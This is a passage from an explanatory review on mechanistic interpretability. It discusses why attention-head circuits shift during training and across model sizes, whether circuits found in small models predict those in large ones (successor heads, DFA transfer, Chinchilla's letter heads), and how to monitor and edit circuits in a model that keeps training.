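The network's strategy changes here, so this isn't a case of a fixed algorithm moving between components. But it does show that one part of a circuit can stay in place while another takes on a new role. Accuracy can also stay steady when the strategy changes, because both strategies give the right label on the training data. Singh and colleagues could tell them apart only by testing the network on sequences with swapped or unfamiliar labels.

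Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found signs of similar recruitment in pretrained models. They studied function-vector heads, whose output summarises the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. They saw no function-vector heads become induction heads.

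Losing the induction heads may barely affect these models' accuracy on such tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but sparing the best function-vector heads hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective mechanism. Their evidence on training is how each head's scores rise and fall, so it doesn't show that heads stopped doing induction because they took on the new function. Nor does a change of function explain the three induction heads that Pythia-1B lost, since those became attention sinks with no apparent new task.

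### Why larger models might use more heads

More heads could give a model more chances to find a useful attention pattern. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose this hypothesis in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, after training small transformers on artificial tasks. In one task, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, so the network had to learn which bits to attend to. Adding heads consistently lowered the loss. With the total width fixed at 128, even 128 one-dimensional heads learned the task. On another task, one-dimensional heads learned much more slowly, probably because each head also had to store information about which rule applied.

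If every head searched independently and had a 1 per cent chance of finding a pattern, the Pythia models would differ as follows.

| Model | Heads | Expected number with the pattern | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Pythia-410M and 1.4B | 384 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 10.2 | over 99.9% |

The 1 per cent figure is made up, but the example shows how the search hypothesis could explain both why larger models learn a task more reliably and why they have more heads in the same role. Tigges and colleagues attribute their larger circuits to these additional heads. The example's weak point is its assumption that heads learn independently. Once one head has found the pattern, the model makes fewer errors on the task, so training pushes the other heads less strongly to learn it. The number of heads would then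 grow more slowly than the table suggests.

Baherwani and colleagues have some evidence from real language models. In ten training runs for each size of Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters, they found the first checkpoint at which the model could do a task. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it. The researchers then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from that checkpoint into the previous one, which recovered most of the new ability. Patching fewer heads had a smaller effect, so the ability was spread across several. Because the researchers chose the number 16, the experiment can't show whether more heads take part in larger models.

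Capacity may also force a model to use several heads for one job. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, considers m items, each of which should attend to exactly one other item. A model represents the items as vectors of width d. If m is much larger than d, the vectors overlap, and a head that serves many items picks up interference from all of them. In Adler's construction, the total width of the queries and keys must grow as follows:

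one head: (m/d)² log m

several heads: (m/d) log m

Splitting the items among small heads is therefore more efficient, even though no item needs to attend to two places. In one-layer experiments, the best number of heads was about 1.65·m/d − 6.6, where m is the number of items and d is the width. For 512 items, that gives about 20 heads at width 32 and about 7 at width 64.

If a model's vectors get wider while its number of heads stays the same, the search hypothesis predicts little change in the circuit, whereas the capacity argument implies that the same set of relations needs fewer heads. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B allow this comparison because they have the same number of heads but vectors of width 1,024 and 2,048. Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits of almost the same size in the two models, which fits the search hypothesis better. However, Adler's capacity argument concerns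 the number of heads a model needs, and a trained model may use more. The wider model may also store more relations, which would use up the extra capacity.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate together, and extraction noise can look like turnover even when none of them is present. Restarting training several times from one checkpoint, with the remaining text in a different order each time, would help distinguish drift from a preference for heads that can implement the algorithm with smaller weights. If drift is the cause, the algorithm should move to different heads in different restarts. If one head needs smaller weights, the algorithm should usually move to that head, and should do so faster when the restarts are repeated with stronger weight decay.

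| Cause | Prediction during training | Prediction for larger models | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | A head's successor already compensates when someone ablates the head before the handover | More removals needed, if larger models have more backups | Repair in finished language models; no test of its link to turnover |
| Drift along flat directions | Size rises and falls without a trend; turnover slows at lower learning rates and for common inputs | More turnover where more heads can share a role | Linear networks |
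| Lower cost | Circuits shrink, and faster with stronger weight decay | Little growth, since extra heads add cost | Grokking in small networks; in language models, only the rank of matrices within heads |
| Recruitment for other work | Heads leave as they gain a new role | Steadier membership, if larger models have heads to spare | Weight swaps in a two-layer transformer; changes in head scores in pretrained models |
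| Search by many heads | Several heads learn the pattern as the ability appears | Size follows the number of heads | Small transformers on artificial tasks; attention patching in Pythia up to 410M |
| Limited capacity | Size grows as the model learns more relations | Fewer heads in wider models for the same relations | One-layer networks |

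## Whether circuits found in small models predict those in large ones

Researchers analyse small models partly because they hope that the results will carry over to large ones. That hope covers several claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the next. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. Heads with the same roles appear in small and large models.
2. The same algorithm connects those roles.
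3. Knowing which components matter in the small model helps researchers find the ones that matter in the large model.
4. Researchers can forecast the size of the large model's circuit.
5. Researchers can rely on an explanation they have checked only in the small model to predict what the large model will do.

### Heads with the same role in many models

Attention heads with the same role appear in models of different sizes and families. Xu found induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", have been found across a wider range of sizes. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2.

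Gould and colleagues test a head using the model's weights, without any running text. They put the vector for "Monday" through the model's first MLP block and then through the head's value and output matrices, and convert the result into logits. The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. They applied the test to eight kinds of sequence, including days, months, letters and the numbers from 1 to 200, and a head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. Chance can't explain such scores, since a head that picked numbers at random would be right about once in 200 tries. But numbers make up about two-thirds of the listed tokens, so a head could qualify without handling days or months.

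The heads' inputs are also similar across models. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found that the head's input encodes a token's position in its sequence separately from which sequence the token belongs to. "February", "second", "2" and "32" share a feature that marks positions ending in 2. They trained a linear classifier to read the last digit of a number from this input, and it also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. They saw similar number representations in other models.

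Gould and colleagues describe this as evidence for a weak form of universality, the hypothesis that different networks form common representations. They compare models by the highest successor score of any head, which shows that successor heads exist but not how many each model has. These heads also have other functions, so identifying one doesn't explain everything it does.

### The same steps in different models

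There is less evidence that the same algorithm connects the roles in models of different sizes. IOI is the main task for which researchers have traced a whole chain of roles across sizes, and the chain persists in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the smallest of Anthropic's current models. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million learned features, many of which represent recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the output. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given and does not explain them.

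One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

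Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the model's own neurons instead of learned features, and found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the answer. Two models from different companies therefore solve this problem in similar steps. The comparison doesn't test the effect of scale, because Anthropic does not publish Haiku's size. Some similarity is also to be expected, because a model that hasn't memorised the answer has few other ways to reach it.

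Direct comparisons between models of different sizes show some changes in how they compute. Lindsey and colleagues measured how many features are active on both a paragraph and its translation, as a share of those active on either. In the middle layers, Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic's summary of the work concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale. The features were learned separately for each model, which could explain part of the difference. If the difference is real, someone who studied only the small model would underestimate how much circuitry a larger model shares between French and Chinese.

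*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 23 prompts. Larger models generally relied less on the token that marks the beginning of the text. In one example, its contribution fell from 0.145 in the smallest model to 0.041 in the largest. However, the larger models corrected some of the smallest model's errors on these prompts, which makes a difference in computation less surprising.

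### Using a small model's circuit to find a large one's

If circuits correspond across model sizes, knowing which components matter in a small model should help researchers find the ones that matter in a large model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this with DFA, a method that learns a table of numbers, W, for converting importance scores for the small model's attention heads and MLP blocks into scores for the large model's.

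1. Score every head and MLP block in the small model on a task, using a gradient estimate. Call the list of scores s. For the Llama-3 model with a billion parameters, it has 528 entries.
2. Multiply s by W, which has a row for each component of the small model and a column for each component of the large one. The result, sW, has one score per component of the large model (700 for the 3B model).
3. Turn each of these scores into a number m between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function.
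4. Run the large model on a corrupted prompt, and replace each component's output with a mixture of its clean and corrupted values:

   mixed output = m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted

5. Compare the resulting predictions with those on the clean prompt, and adjust W to reduce

   loss = KL divergence from the clean predictions + λ × average m

The second term of the loss, with weight λ, stops W from selecting the whole model. Training W requires many runs of the large model, so the method saves computation only if researchers reuse W for further tasks. For a new task, they need to score only the small model.

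Shao and colleagues used six tasks: IOI, simple multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. In the most demanding test, they trained W on all but one task and applied it to the one left out. They then kept more and more of the large model's components, in order of predicted importance, and plotted faithfulness against the share kept. The score is the area under this curve. An untrained W scores about 0.25, which is the area if faithfulness stays at 0 until half the components are kept and then rises in a straight line to 1.

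The table gives averages over the tasks (five for Qwen-2.5, excluding addition). "Direct" means the researchers scored the large model's own components. The last column, calculated from the scores for individual tasks, is the improvement over an untrained W as a share of the improvement with direct scoring.

| Small model → large model | Untrained W | DFA, unseen task | Direct | Share of the direct improvement |
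|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 150% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 43% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 7% |

For Llama-3 1B to 3B, DFA beat direct scoring on average, mostly because direct scoring barely worked on three of the tasks. Direct scoring reached 0.28 on IOI, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, while DFA reached 0.31, 0.51 and 0.49. On the three tasks where direct scoring worked, DFA did about as well on one (0.48 against 0.47) and worse on the other two. The arithmetic results are still useful because the small model helped identify components that direct scoring missed. Shao and colleagues suggest that gradient estimates may be cleaner in small models.

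Controls show that the small model's scores are informative. Shuffling them among the small model's components lowered the result from 0.51 to 0.34 for addition and from 0.48 to 0.27 for multiple choice. On the easy science questions, however, shuffling lowered it only from 0.47 to 0.40, so most of the improvement there did not depend on which small-model components mattered. Matching layers by relative depth, without any training, scored 0.25 on every task.

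The decline in the other pairs looks steeper here than in the paper's own figures because Shao and colleagues divide the DFA score by the direct score without first subtracting the 0.25 that an untrained W gets. For multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, their method gives a recovery of 28 per cent, while subtracting the baseline from both scores gives 6 per cent.

But the poor results for Qwen-2.5 don't prove that the circuits fail to correspond, because the training method also failed to find a good circuit when it didn't have to transfer anything. Shao and colleagues tested this by training W on the same task they tested it on. In that setup, W has enough free parameters to produce any set of scores for the large model, whatever the small model's scores are. W could therefore have reproduced the good circuits that direct scoring had found, but the averages were only 0.29 to 0.31.

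The same problem complicates the most surprising result, on IOI in GPT-2. The direct circuits scored 1.42 in GPT-2 medium and 1.30 in GPT-2 large, while the circuits predicted from GPT-2 small scored 0.25 in both, no better than with an untrained W. Training W on IOI itself gave only 0.22 and 0.30. So far, DFA shows that a small model's circuit can help for one pair of fairly similar models. A better training method might extend this to other pairs.

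### Forecasting circuit size

Researchers could test a forecast by fitting a trend to small models, predicting the count in a larger one and then measuring it. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues show how much the prediction would depend on the method. Pythia-410M has 2.67 times as many heads as Pythia-160M, and Pythia-2.8B has 2.67 times as many again. If circuits grow by the same factor at both steps, the forecasts for Pythia-2.8B are:

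| Search method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Forecast for Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, same threshold | 1,396 edges | 2,073 edges | about 3,100 |
| EAP-IG, about half the model's accuracy | roughly 2,800 | roughly 11,000 | about 43,000 |

The two methods' forecasts differ 14-fold. The methods had different accuracy targets, but nobody knows which forecast, if either, would hold at the next model size.

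The choice of unit can matter even more. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement were about 100 times smaller when they counted activations inside the MLP blocks instead of the coordinates of the blocks' outputs. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.

Correlations across models may not help predict circuits in larger models either. For the copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the share of edges common to all word-frequency bands with the circuit's share of the graph. The correlation was 0.96 when they pooled all five models, but averaged 0.01 within individual models. The pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between the models, and using it to forecast a sixth would require assuming that the same pattern holds for that model.

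### What failed to generalise in Chinchilla

Before researchers apply an explanation to a larger model, it should at least hold for new inputs in the model where they found it. An early attempt to explain a large model directly shows how hard this can be. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the right answer. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and covered only six topics on which Chinchilla did well.

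Three standard methods used on small models also worked on this one: calculating each component's direct contribution to the logits, inspecting where heads attend, and activation patching. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct contribution to the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. These components are mostly near the circuit's output, and Lieberum and colleagues left much of the earlier part unexplored.

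Researchers relying on what they knew of small models could have guessed the wrong algorithm for Chinchilla. In Lieberum and colleagues' account, some heads carry information about the right answer to the end of the prompt, where "correct letter" heads use it to find the matching letter and raise its logit. By analogy with induction heads, Chinchilla might instead have copied each letter onto the text of its answer, then attended to the right text and read off the letter. Lieberum and colleagues ruled this out because the output heads attend to the letters themselves.

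What do these heads look for? The researchers compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list. If so, the heads should work with any labels. They then varied the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
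| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | Recovered one third to half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | The heads did not seem to contribute, and Chinchilla itself did poorly |

Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use both an item's place in the list and the identity of its label. The simpler explanation, that the heads find the nth item, fitted the original questions well, and only tests with unusual labels showed that it was incomplete. An explanation checked on one kind of prompt in a small model could have a similar gap, and a researcher wouldn't find it without testing the large model.

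Attribution graphs are more detailed but still have this problem. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases they can explain only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose which cases to present, so the published examples are probably easier to explain than typical prompts.

### Abilities that small models lack

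Researchers can compare algorithms across model sizes only on tasks that the small model can do. Those tasks are more likely to have one simple solution, so finding the same algorithm in both models may be weak evidence about abilities that only large models have. If a task has k equally good solutions and each model learns one at random, two models learn the same one with probability 1/k. When k is 1, they always match, whether or not models tend to learn the same solution when there are several.

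In the Chinchilla family, only the large model could reliably answer multiple-choice questions by letter. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters got 25 and 26 per cent of the MMLU questions right this way, which is about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter model got 68 per cent. Circuits in the smaller models therefore could not have shown how the large one chose letters.

But researchers may be able to train a small model to do a task that once needed a large one. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is inherently hard. More recently, OLMo-2-1B learned a simple multiple-choice task in its last stage of training. Even when a small model learns such a task, its circuit might not match the large model's.

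A small model's circuit may be a poor guide to a large model's when a task has many solutions, as addition does. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku runs several calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5, and together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not appear in the graph. A small model could add correctly by memorising sums, by carrying, or by a different mixture of estimates.

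A single model can also handle versions of the same task differently. Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found for one version of a task also worked on the other versions, and the results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Pairs tested | Worked both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Naming the object in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
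| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Unlike completing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform, IOI does not seem to have one simple solution, even though small models can do it. The persistence of the IOI algorithm across Pythia is therefore more informative, because the models could have solved the task somewhat differently. For the same reason, the finding is limited to the kinds of sentence that Tigges and colleagues used.

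### Harder abilities may reuse known parts

A large model can gain some new abilities by combining parts that small models also have. When it does, research on those parts remains useful even if the small models can't do the whole task.

The best evidence for reuse comes from the addition features in Haiku. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in astronomical tables, columns of costs and academic citations. One citation gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same feature for plain sums and for dates.

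However, they don't know how the model recognises that a citation requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. Research on plain sums would not reveal this part of the ability.

Whole circuits can also overlap. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares IOI with a task in which the model must give the colour of an object described earlier. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits share 78 per cent of their heads. Both tasks involve picking one item from a list in the text, so a shared algorithm is plausible.

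Shared components alone are weak evidence that two tasks share a step, because circuits for unrelated tasks overlap too. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. To show that two tasks share a step, researchers have to change the step and see the expected change in both tasks, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the addition feature.

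### Monitoring and editing a model that keeps training

Components can enter and leave a circuit during training, so monitoring a fixed list of heads may stop working without warning. If another head takes over the role, the listed heads become inactive while the behaviour continues. Identifying heads by their role is likely to work for longer, because the test for that role can be rerun to find the current heads. The test for successor heads is especially convenient because it needs only the model's weights. Developers could run it on every head at each checkpoint, then ablate the heads it finds to confirm that the model still uses them.

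The method used to describe a circuit also matters. Learned features are specific to the version of the model they were trained on, and Arora and colleagues note that using them throughout training takes extra computation. A model's own neurons are available at every checkpoint, but what each neuron does can change. Even a good description of what components do can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as the account of Chinchilla's letter heads did. Developers should therefore repeat the test with varied prompts as well as at new checkpoints.

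Editing needs more caution, because changing a component can affect other tasks that use it. Li and Subramani separated the heads and MLP blocks found only in one task's circuit from those it shared with another task. For addition, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Li and Subramani note that this applies less directly to methods that adjust a direction in the model's activations instead of a whole component.

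After an edit, developers would need to test unrelated abilities as well as the behaviour they meant to change. If training then continues, they would need to find the components behind that behaviour again and repeat the tests, since the behaviour could return through heads that the edit did not change.
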